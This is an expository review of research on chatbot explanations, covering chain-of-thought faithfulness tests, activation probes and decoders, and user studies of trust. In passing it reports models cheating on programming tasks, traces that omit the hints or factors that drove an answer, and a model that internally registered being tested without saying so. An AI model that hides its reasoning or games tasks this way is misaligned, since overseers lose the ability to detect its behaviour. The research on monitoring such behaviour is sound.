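Young also compared the traces with the answers that followed them. By keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, but answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, so brevity could explain much of this gap. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

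### When the task requires the reasoning

Most hint tests use questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. It can choose B first and then write a trace of plausible arguments for it. This should be harder when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. If the traveller wants a journey with three changes, the model has to work out each arrival time before it can choose the next train, and an error in the trace would probably lead to a wrong journey.

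Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and their experiments support it. According to Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, theirs is one of only two earlier studies in which the models demonstrably needed the trace. In both, readers of the traces could identify what the researchers were looking for with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues, whose automatic readers reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks. Even an incomplete trace can expose cheating, since one sentence about the plan is enough.

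Bürger and colleagues then found a limit to the argument. They gave models difficult thyroid cases with symptoms, laboratory values and personal details. They selected cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the reasoning could not be decoration for an answer the model already had. To find out which details mattered, they removed one detail at a time. Let p₁ be the probability of a correct diagnosis with the detail and p₀ the probability without it. The share of correct diagnoses that depended on the detail is at least

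(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if stating the patient's sex raises the model's success from 40% to 50%, at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses depended on that information. In the experiments, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses and another clinical detail at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be a good medical reason, but a doctor reading the trace would not know that the model had used it.

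Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the reasoning needed to reach the answer from the reasoning needed to take each factor into account. The model may need many written steps to interpret the laboratory values, yet take the patient's sex into account in a single unwritten step. The railway chatbot might have to write out every connection and still favour the more expensive ticket without mentioning price. The researchers expect a factor to appear reliably in the written reasoning only if the model has to reason about that factor at length. They tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, so the percentages may differ for larger models.

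### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as false ones. A short text cannot list everything that affected a large network, so a missing hint does not prove that the reasons given are untrue. They first repeated the test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of traces failing. They then examined the failed traces in other ways.

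One check replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. This happened for more than 20% of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60% in the best case among the small models. Another check altered the model itself so that it unlearned one reasoning step, then tested whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. The two checks often disagreed about which model was more faithful, so neither is conclusive.

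The researchers also let the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and it barely rose for less conspicuous hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. However, if a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent tries would still be about 89%. A user normally sees one trace, and would therefore see the hint mentioned only 13% of the time.

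Their best evidence comes from swapping traces. They took traces that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it, and inserted them after the original question, which contained no hint. If the probability of answer B is 10% with the original trace and 30% with the swapped one, the swapped trace alone carries 20 percentage points of the hint's effect. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so these traces did influence the answers.

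This weakens the claim that such traces are invented after the fact, but it should not reassure a user much. The arguments in the trace did help to produce answer B, but the professor's opinion had biased them, and a reader who doesn't know this will think the case for B is stronger than it is. Omissions are also hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that readers noticed missing steps in a model's reasoning only 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions.

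### What the hint test leaves out

A trace can pass the hint test and still be wrong about everything else. For example, a trace that cites the professor passes even if it also supports B with an invented historical fact. The test also leaves out every case in which the answer stays the same, although those traces may contain false reasons too.

A faithful trace doesn't imply a correct answer either, because a model can accurately report mistaken reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and sets of questions. Li and colleagues describe a model that analysed some code and claimed that certain hidden characters would cause a memory error. Three other language models, all given the reference answer, accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it because the mechanism was impossible. Across 59 such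 analyses, the three models matched the human verdict 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

Even an informative trace may add little to what the reader can already see. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect which answers a model had tailored to a user's preference. With the trace, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The trace raised its score by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker detector gained slightly more from the trace.

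Planted hints also differ from most influences on a chatbot in ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on more general questions. They instead take odd behaviour from real conversations and edit the prompt to look for its cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, a Gemma model misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although they did not function as a maximum and minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

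This approach tests whether an explanation predicts what the chatbot does when the prompt changes, so it works for any reason a chatbot gives, with or without a trace. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of conversation not in the training data. Training them to write the causes in their own words gave mixed results, perhaps because a model then has to find the cause as well as judge it.

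## Can users read what the model represents internally?

A chatbot's written reasons can leave out something that influenced its reply, so some researchers look for the influence inside the language model. As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. A second program can convert these activations into something readable, such as an age group or a sentence.

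### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. Suppose the railway's engineers want to know whether their chatbot has inferred that the traveller is a student. They collect conversations with people whose occupation they know, and record the activations at one layer of the network. They then fit a weight for each number in the vector. For activations a, weights w and a constant b, the probe computes

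P(student) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))).

If w · a + b is 1.2, the probability is 0.77. Training changes only w and b, not the chatbot. Researchers keep the formula simple because a more powerful classifier could itself infer the user's occupation from traces of the conversation, whereas a linear probe can succeed only if the information is already there in an accessible form.

The probe's weights, w, also define a direction in the model's activation space. Moving the activations along w raises the probe's estimate that the user is a student, and moving them the opposite way lowers it. This makes it possible to change the chatbot's inference about the user as well as read it.

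### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their system, TalkTuner, displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat and updates them as the conversation goes on. Each attribute has its own categories, which for age are child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

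The estimates can change on very little evidence. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, "Hi, how are you?" may shift the estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio may shift it to older adult. The version the Center describes also estimates racial background.

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models play users with assigned attributes. The probes accurately predicted the attributes of other simulated users. Real people are probably harder to classify. A model told to play an older adult may mention grandchildren and retirement, clues that a real 70-year-old asking about the 8:15 train doesn't give.

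Users can also correct the dashboard. If someone sets the education level to "college", the program adds a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations while the chatbot writes its reply:

new a = a + k × w

The number k sets the strength of the intervention. Chen and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers might depend on who was asking, and the replies changed to suit the selected kind of user. They trained separate probes for reading and for control, and the control probes were better at changing the replies. The direction that best predicts an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the chatbot's replies.

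Nineteen people then tried the system. They liked seeing the chatbot's internal state, and being able to adjust it gave them a greater sense of control. They could also change an attribute, ask again and see whether the chatbot treated another kind of user differently, which helped them expose biased behaviour. Some were uncomfortable that a program was working out who they were and raised privacy concerns. The display also affected how much they trusted the chatbot.

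The chatbot makes the same inferences whether or not users can see them, so their discomfort is not a reason to remove the dashboard. But the study was small, and it examined people's reactions without testing whether the dashboard helped them recognise wrong answers.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model does not use. The traveller's messages may contain signs that she is a student, and the activations may preserve those signs even if nothing later in the network uses them. The dashboard would then correctly report "student", but this would not explain the reply she received.

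The control experiment best answers this objection. If pushing the activations along a direction changes the replies as expected, later parts of the network must respond to that direction. Some readable features fail this test. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

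A successful push shows only that the attribute can affect replies, and a large k may put the network into a state that no real conversation would produce. To find out whether the attribute affected a particular reply, someone has to change it and generate that reply again. If the traveller switches "student" to "retired" and the chatbot still refuses her the 8:15, her inferred occupation was probably not the reason. She can run this check herself on a dashboard with controls, but not on a read-only display.

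### Showing the chatbot's traits

TalkTuner shows how the chatbot represents the user, while two later interfaces show tendencies of the chatbot itself, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tested the first of these in *Neural Transparency* (2025). They asked people to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. A circular chart showed the chatbot's personality as predicted from the model's activations. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The chart increased their trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

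The same team's *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) put the chart in a working chat window and updated it after every message. The researchers measured six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. For empathy, they had the model answer 40 questions under five pairs of opposite instructions, one empathetic and one unempathetic in each pair. Subtracting the average activations of the unempathetic answers from those of the empathetic ones gave a trait vector v. The score for a new message is

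s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

where a is the activation vector at the end of the user's message and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A score of 0.5 means that the activations extend half the length of v in the empathetic direction. The program rescales the scores so that users can compare traits. Because it takes the reading before the model starts to write, the chart can change before the reply appears.

Each of the study's 246 participants chatted for ten minutes with one chatbot and no chart, then for ten minutes with another. In the second session, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 had the updating one, which also plotted each trait's history and flagged the largest change. After chatting, everyone rated the six traits, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the average internal scores.

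People with either chart came closer to the scores than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). People with the updating chart came closer than those with the fixed one by a similar amount (d = 0.32, p = 0.037), and the benefit appeared mostly with a chatbot instructed to role-play. Over the study, people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour and trusted it more, while people with a chart did not.

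The main difficulty is that the researchers used the same scores to draw the chart and to mark the answers. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the answer, because they had to judge a whole conversation rather than one reading. But someone who watched the updating chart had seen every number that went into the average. The chart also taught people the scale. A participant without the chart might recognise a chatbot as empathetic, rate it 0.8 and be marked wrong because the internal score was 0.3. The result shows that people can read and remember such a display, but not that they judge the chatbot's behaviour better.

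One participant saw the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The internal score had turned sharply negative after a question about retirement savings, so the participant had noticed from the text alone that the chart was out of date. Another participant, who asked for advice on making friends, ignored the updating chart and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score had been negative throughout, averaging −0.38, and the researchers count the rating as a large error. However, the replies read as supportive, and the text may matter more than the activations to someone seeking advice.

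Whether that participant was wrong depends on how well the scores measure empathy. When Karny and colleagues wrote system prompts asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, the scores closely followed the requested level (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait, where 1 is a perfect fit). Three people rated a sample of these prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. Neither check compared the scores with independent ratings of the replies that participants received. A prompt that demands a certain level of empathy is also easier to score than a conversation about friendship.

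### Translating activity into sentences

A probe or trait vector can report only the properties its builders chose in advance. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, lets people put questions to the activations in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes its two stages:

1. A commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, together with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers run the prompts through the target model and save its activations.
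2. They train a second model, the decoder, to answer the questions when it receives the activations.

Earlier methods inserted activations into a model that had no training in reading them. LatentQA trains a decoder to read them, but according to the survey, what the decoder learns may not carry over to new kinds of activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) addresses this by training decoders on more varied tasks and testing them on tasks very different from those used in training. According to the paper, researchers had previously built such decoders for narrow purposes. For example, Choi and colleagues built one that described a model's beliefs about its user, much as TalkTuner does with categories.

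*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, developed at Anthropic, that learns to describe activations without prepared questions and answers. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible, so the description has to carry information about the original.

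The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. They revealed user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also helped auditors find cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

### When the translation is wrong

Like a written reason, a description of the activations can be plausible without being faithful. The decoder that writes it is a language model, so its own knowledge and tendencies can shape the description. Given activations from a conversation about bicycles and trains, it may mention the rush-hour rule only because the rule is a likely consideration.

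*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that methods for describing a model's activations in words could do well on existing tests without any access to the target model's internals, since the input text was enough to answer the questions. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the decoder rather than from the target model. A good test therefore needs facts that the decoder cannot infer from the conversation.

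Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training their system to rebuild the vector does not directly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. A false detail may not harm the reconstruction, and the two parts could come to use a word in a sense that no human reader would expect. The researchers therefore check important findings with other methods, including changing the prompt. They also tested the descriptions on a model that developers had deliberately made to misbehave. Automated investigators that could read the descriptions did better than those using other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is stronger evidence than a description sounding plausible, but it supports using the descriptions as leads to investigate, not as findings.

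The results can also be hard to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers could not get LatentQA to work from the released code and trained model, though they did not take this as proof that the method fails. They instead used a simpler technique without a trained decoder, and 100 of its 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

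Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its text may reveal less of its reasoning. Monitors that inspect activations can catch problems that the text does not show, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

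### Few of these tools reach users

Most tools for reading activations are meant for developers and researchers, who can repeat an experiment when a reading looks doubtful. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), for example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the J++ lens, which lists concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out misleading words. Anyone can try it online, but interpreting the output takes some knowledge of how language models work.

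*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a review of interfaces built on internal representations, identifies only three for lay users: TalkTuner and the two trait displays. Two of the three come from the same small team, and all three show categories or scores rather than translated sentences. Users would find a sentence easier to read than a chart, but they would also believe it more readily. An engineer who reads "the chatbot thinks the passenger is a student" can check it by altering the conversation, but a passenger would have to trust it unless the interface let them change the inference and ask again.

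## Do explanations make people trust and understand a chatbot more?

Companies often add explanations hoping that users will trust and understand the chatbot more. Experiments have had mixed results, partly because researchers measure "trust" and "understanding" in several different ways.

### What the measurements record

In a trust questionnaire, people rate statements such as "I trust this assistant" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), often along with statements about satisfaction or usefulness. The answers measure how someone feels at that moment, but not whether they would act on the chatbot's advice or whether the chatbot deserves the rating.

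The statements also differ between studies. The "understanding and trust" score in *Watching AI Think* combines one statement about trust with three about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so someone can give a high score without understanding the chatbot. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, wrote 12 questions on faith, reliance, satisfaction and comprehension for a health chatbot. Participants' answers fell into two or three groups instead of these four, and the grouping changed with the disease the chatbot diagnosed.

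The simplest way to measure understanding is again a rating, for example of the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation". But an unfaithful explanation can get a high rating, as the railway chatbot's bicycle rule would have. The clarity ratings in the spreadsheet study *ChatrEx* have the same weakness.

Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do next. For example, a traveller might have to predict how a chatbot will answer someone who wants to take a folding bicycle on the 8:15. Researchers need to compare the scores with a baseline, because if the chatbot refuses eight of the ten test requests, a person who always predicts a refusal scores 80% without understanding the chatbot.

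Behaviour is the most direct evidence of reliance. Researchers can count how often people accept the system's answer or, when the answer is a number, calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the traveller guesses that a journey takes 60 minutes, the chatbot tells her 90, and she settles on 80. She has moved 20 of the 30 minutes towards the chatbot's answer, so the weight is 20/30, or 0.67. The weight would be the same whether the journey really took 90 minutes or 60, because it doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct.

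Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured trust by how often people agreed with a language model's recommendations. They had 752 people use the recommendations to screen job candidates. In half of the rounds, participants also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. Participants agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. Seeing the reasoning made people rely more on a model that they knew lacked important information, and the personality rating improved their decisions less than it did without the reasoning.

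### Two tasks, two different winners

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with the decision an AI system was meant to help people make. The system was simulated and was not a chatbot. It judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and explained its judgement by either showing four similar plates or listing the ingredients it had recognised. It misjudged a quarter of the meals.

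In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the system would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the real one. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 received recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

| | Predicting the system's decision | Judging the meal |
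|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient list (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the system erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the system erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

People who predicted the system's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while people who judged the meals trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Yet those judging the meals rejected more of the system's errors when they saw similar plates. A designer who relied on trust ratings from the real task would therefore have chosen the explanation that left more errors uncaught. Prediction scores and ratings of understanding would not have helped the designer choose, because they were about the same for both explanations.

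Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's decision, but when judging a meal they can just accept the recommendation. When another 11 participants judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

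The second experiment also suggests that explanations raise trust in general. People who saw them rated their trust at 3.56, compared with 3.17 for those who saw only recommendations. But the lower figure comes from just 19 people, and the statistical test treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable, because each of the 65 participants saw both. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

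### When a person plays the chatbot

*Exploring the Impact of Explainability on Trust and Acceptance of Conversational Agents* (Joshi, Graefe and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that helps people plan a holiday. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person did some or all of the chatbot's work while participants believed they were dealing with a machine. Sixty people used a version with either low or high explainability. The level of explainability significantly affected their understanding, trust and acceptance, and trust and acceptance were higher with the high-explainability version.

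This design lets researchers vary the explanations without a program's mistakes affecting the results. However, the study cannot show whether the added trust was deserved. Trust is deserved if the system is right about as often as its users expect, and a person's performance in a laboratory does not reveal how often a real holiday chatbot would be right. No model chose the recommendations, so there was also no computation for the explanations to describe faithfully or unfaithfully. A test of deserved trust would need a working chatbot that sometimes recommends a bad plan, such as a hotel that is closed in the chosen month. Good explanations would lower users' trust in those cases.

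A study that uses a real language model still has the problem if the explanation has no connection to the reply. In *Watching AI Think*, 234 participants described a habit or a difficult feeling to a chatbot. Before its suggestion appeared, two groups saw a panel of "thinking" text for five seconds. One group read that the chatbot aimed to give expert, evidence-based guidance, and the other read that it aimed to be empathetic. A third group saw no such text. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups, so the group promised expert guidance did not get more expert suggestions.

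Even so, that promise raised the "understanding and trust" score from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. One participant said the panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". Ratings of the chatbot's competence and people's desire to use it again did not change significantly.

### Explanations judged alone and side by side

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a news headline. They saw responses in 11 styles, written with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some gave reasons before the headline and others gave them after. In two styles, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false explanation.

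Participants first rated each response on its own. The style made no significant difference to whether they thought the response made sense (p = 0.86), found it useful (p = 0.92) or trusted the assistant (p = 0.60). Average ratings were all close to 4 out of 5, including those for the false explanations.

Participants then ranked the responses side by side by trustworthiness. They placed responses with ordinary explanations above those with deliberately false ones, and both above the response with no explanation.

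That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the response without reasons opened by saying that the assistant had thought carefully, and some participants said this kind of statement lowered their trust. A plain headline might have done better. Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted reasons at all, since some counted a lack of explanation in a response's favour and others counted it against the response.

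The ranking also does not show that people can recognise an unfaithful explanation. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the model's ordinary explanations reflected its reasoning, which they acknowledge is doubtful. One of the two false styles based its explanation on randomly chosen examples, so participants may have noticed the text was irrelevant. A false explanation that suited the headline would be harder to spot. Chatbot users normally see one reply at a time, so the first set of ratings is closer to ordinary use.

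In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers from retrieval-augmented systems side by side, one objectively better than the other. Participants did not always trust the better answer more, and some ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

### Health, films, moral advice and data

Woodcock and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments on a chatbot's explanations. They showed 750 healthy people a three-minute video of a symptom checker that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease of the arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of three explanations or none:

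- It named the symptoms behind the diagnosis.
- It stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis.
- It told the user which missing symptom would have changed the diagnosis.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust for migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues suggest that people need no explanation for a disease they know, and that explanations matter more for an unfamiliar one. The first claim is plausible, but the result for temporal arteritis is too weak to support the second. The disease affected answers even among people who received no explanation (p = 0.006), so explanations cannot fully account for the difference between diseases. With about 94 people for each combination of disease and explanation, the study could have missed a small effect.

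*Why or Why Not* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested a chatbot that recommended films to 310 people and justified why it had recommended a film or why it had not recommended another. The justifications had no direct effect on trust, but they had an indirect one, in that people who thought the justification was good and the chatbot transparent also trusted it more. It is uncertain which caused which, because someone who already likes a chatbot may rate its justifications generously.

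*Justification optional* describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,269 people received advice on a moral dilemma. They did not accept the advice more readily when it came with an argument. This held whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or to a human moral adviser.

Explanations can work better when they help the user check a statement. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers gave up between filling a cart and checking out. When users point at the number, they see that 67.3% of all these visitors filled a cart and 36% went on to check out. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all these visitors; of those who filled a cart, about 47% (31.3/67.3) gave up.

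Law and colleagues compared these displays with program code and with no explanation in two experiments of 90 people each. When every statement was correct, people who could see the steps judged them more accurate than people without explanations did. When some statements were wrong, people who could see the steps judged the wrong ones less accurate than either other group did. Asking a general question about trust in the chatbot could have hidden these effects, because they go in opposite directions.

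The table brings together the experiments that varied what a system told users about its own output.

| Study | Design | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Holiday chatbot, Wizard of Oz, low or high explainability | 60 | Significant effects on understanding, trust and acceptance; the last two rose |
| *Watching AI Think* | Support chatbot with "thinking" about expertise, about empathy, or none | 234 | Understanding-and-trust score of 71.6, 65.4 and 61.7; only expertise differed significantly from none |
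| Sharma and colleagues | Headline assistant, 11 response styles | 99 | No difference when rated alone; explanations ranked higher side by side |
| Woodcock and colleagues | Video of symptom checker, three explanations or none | 750 | No significant effect of explanation type on trust |
| *Why or Why Not* | Film chatbot, "why" or "why not" justifications | 310 | Only an indirect effect on trust |
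| *Justification optional* | Moral advice with or without an argument | 1,269 | No difference in acceptance |
| Law and colleagues | Data chatbot with analysis steps, code or no explanation | 90 + 90 | With steps, correct statements seemed more accurate and wrong ones less |
| Chen and colleagues | Hiring aid with long, short or no reasoning | 752 | Agreement of 81.7%, 81.3% and 77.3% when people knew more than the model |

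Two of the three largest samples produced null results, so small sample sizes don't explain those results. The prominence of the explanation may matter more, though no experiment in the table tested this directly. The symptom checker's explanation was a single sentence in a three-minute video, whereas the hiring aid's reasoning appeared word by word as the participant watched, and the "thinking" panel was the only thing on screen for five seconds.

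### What else makes people trust a chatbot?

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that transparency is not the main source of trust in chatbots. They name four stronger ones:

- **Fluency:** people take smooth, relevant language as a sign of intelligence and reliability.
- **Social presence:** a chatbot that seems human or empathetic invites social responses, which replace critical evaluation.
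- **Consistency and responsiveness:** prompt, confident answers that agree with each other lead users to expect reliability.
- **Ease of use:** people trust a chatbot that saves them effort because it seems to work.

They add that transparency could even reduce trust, because it may reveal how uncertain the system is or how much personal data went into it. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson, who can win a customer's trust without serving the customer's interests. Their position paper presents no new data, so the argument has to be tested against other people's experiments.

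Several results fit it. Sharma's participants trusted fluent replies about equally, regardless of the reasons given, and people found moral advice just as acceptable without an argument. The "thinking" panel raised trust although it didn't show how the chatbot produced its suggestion. *An initial model of trust in chatbots for customer service* surveyed 154 people who had just used one of four company chatbots, and found that perceived expertise and responsiveness were among the factors related to trust. The company's brand, the risk involved and the person's general tendency to trust were also related to it, but none of these is on Gulati and Oliver's list.

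The evidence for social presence is weaker. In *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, a randomised trial with 494 people, presenting a symptom checker as human-like had no meaningful effect on trust. In *Watching AI Think*, the empathetic text made the chatbot seem significantly warmer (4.71 out of 7, versus 4.01 with no text) but did not significantly raise the score for understanding and trust. The text about expertise raised that score without making the chatbot seem significantly warmer. Apparent expertise seems to matter more than warmth to people seeking advice.

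Other experiments conflict with the claim that transparency has little influence. More explanation increased trust in the holiday planner, and displayed reasoning increased agreement with the hiring aid. Gulati and Oliver could reply that users take such text as a sign of competence, whether or not it makes the system more transparent. That would fit the results for the "thinking" panel but not those for the data chatbot, where people used the analysis steps to rate wrong statements lower.

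None of these experiments compared fluent replies with clumsy ones, so they cannot show that fluency matters more than transparency. Researchers would have to vary both, giving some people a fluent reply with no reasons and others a clumsy reply with good reasons. To test consistency, they would also need to follow users for more than one session.

Trust may also depend on who makes the assistant. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (2022) examined how people's views of voice assistants changed after reading different descriptions of them. Explanations about privacy and about reliability drew contrasting reactions, and people responded well to assistants that could work offline. But trust in the manufacturer was the strongest predictor of trust in the assistant, so explaining a single reply probably does little to increase trust among people who distrust the manufacturer.

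### The pattern in 107 experiments

In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and Peters (2026) reviewed 107 experiments on AI explanations, most of them not about chatbots. They searched 20 leading journals and conferences in May 2025 and followed up references. They sorted the results by type without calculating an average effect, so the review shows which findings recur but not how large the effects are.

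Many of the experiments found that explanations increased trust, some found no effect, and a few found that trust fell. When a system's accuracy was low or moderate, explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, and a reduction is a good result if the system is unreliable.

The findings on understanding are also mixed. In some experiments, explanations helped people understand what a system could and could not do, but revealing a model's internal workings did not reliably improve understanding, perhaps because it exposed too much complexity. Confidence scores, which contain no reasons, did not help people understand a system's reasoning. Explanations made people more likely to accept advice in most of the experiments that measured this, though others found no significant change.

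Reinhard and colleagues note that many researchers used mock-ups, written scenarios or Wizard of Oz designs, and only a few tested a working AI system. Few studies measured whether people noticed the system's errors, which people can miss even when they understand the model. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could predict a model's behaviour still missed its mistakes when the display gave them too much information.

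## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

To test this, researchers have to include some answers they know are wrong, then measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose passengers accept 60% of the railway chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and these rates rise to 75% and 55% when the chatbot shows its reasoning. Passengers now believe the chatbot more, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 percentage points. Reasoning helps them tell the difference only if it widens this gap. When half of the answers are wrong, a person's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, which is 60% both with and without the reasoning.

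### Supporting details and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person was asked one general knowledge question (such as whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo), one question about health or law, and one mathematics problem. Across the 48 attempts, participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first answers and with 9 of its 13 wrong ones.

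Participants then tried the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 attempts, but their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight.

Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of these cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant discovered this only from the sources. Other participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for instance by giving two years for Tesla's first car.

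Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. They use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, whether or not these describe how the model reached it. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

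| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
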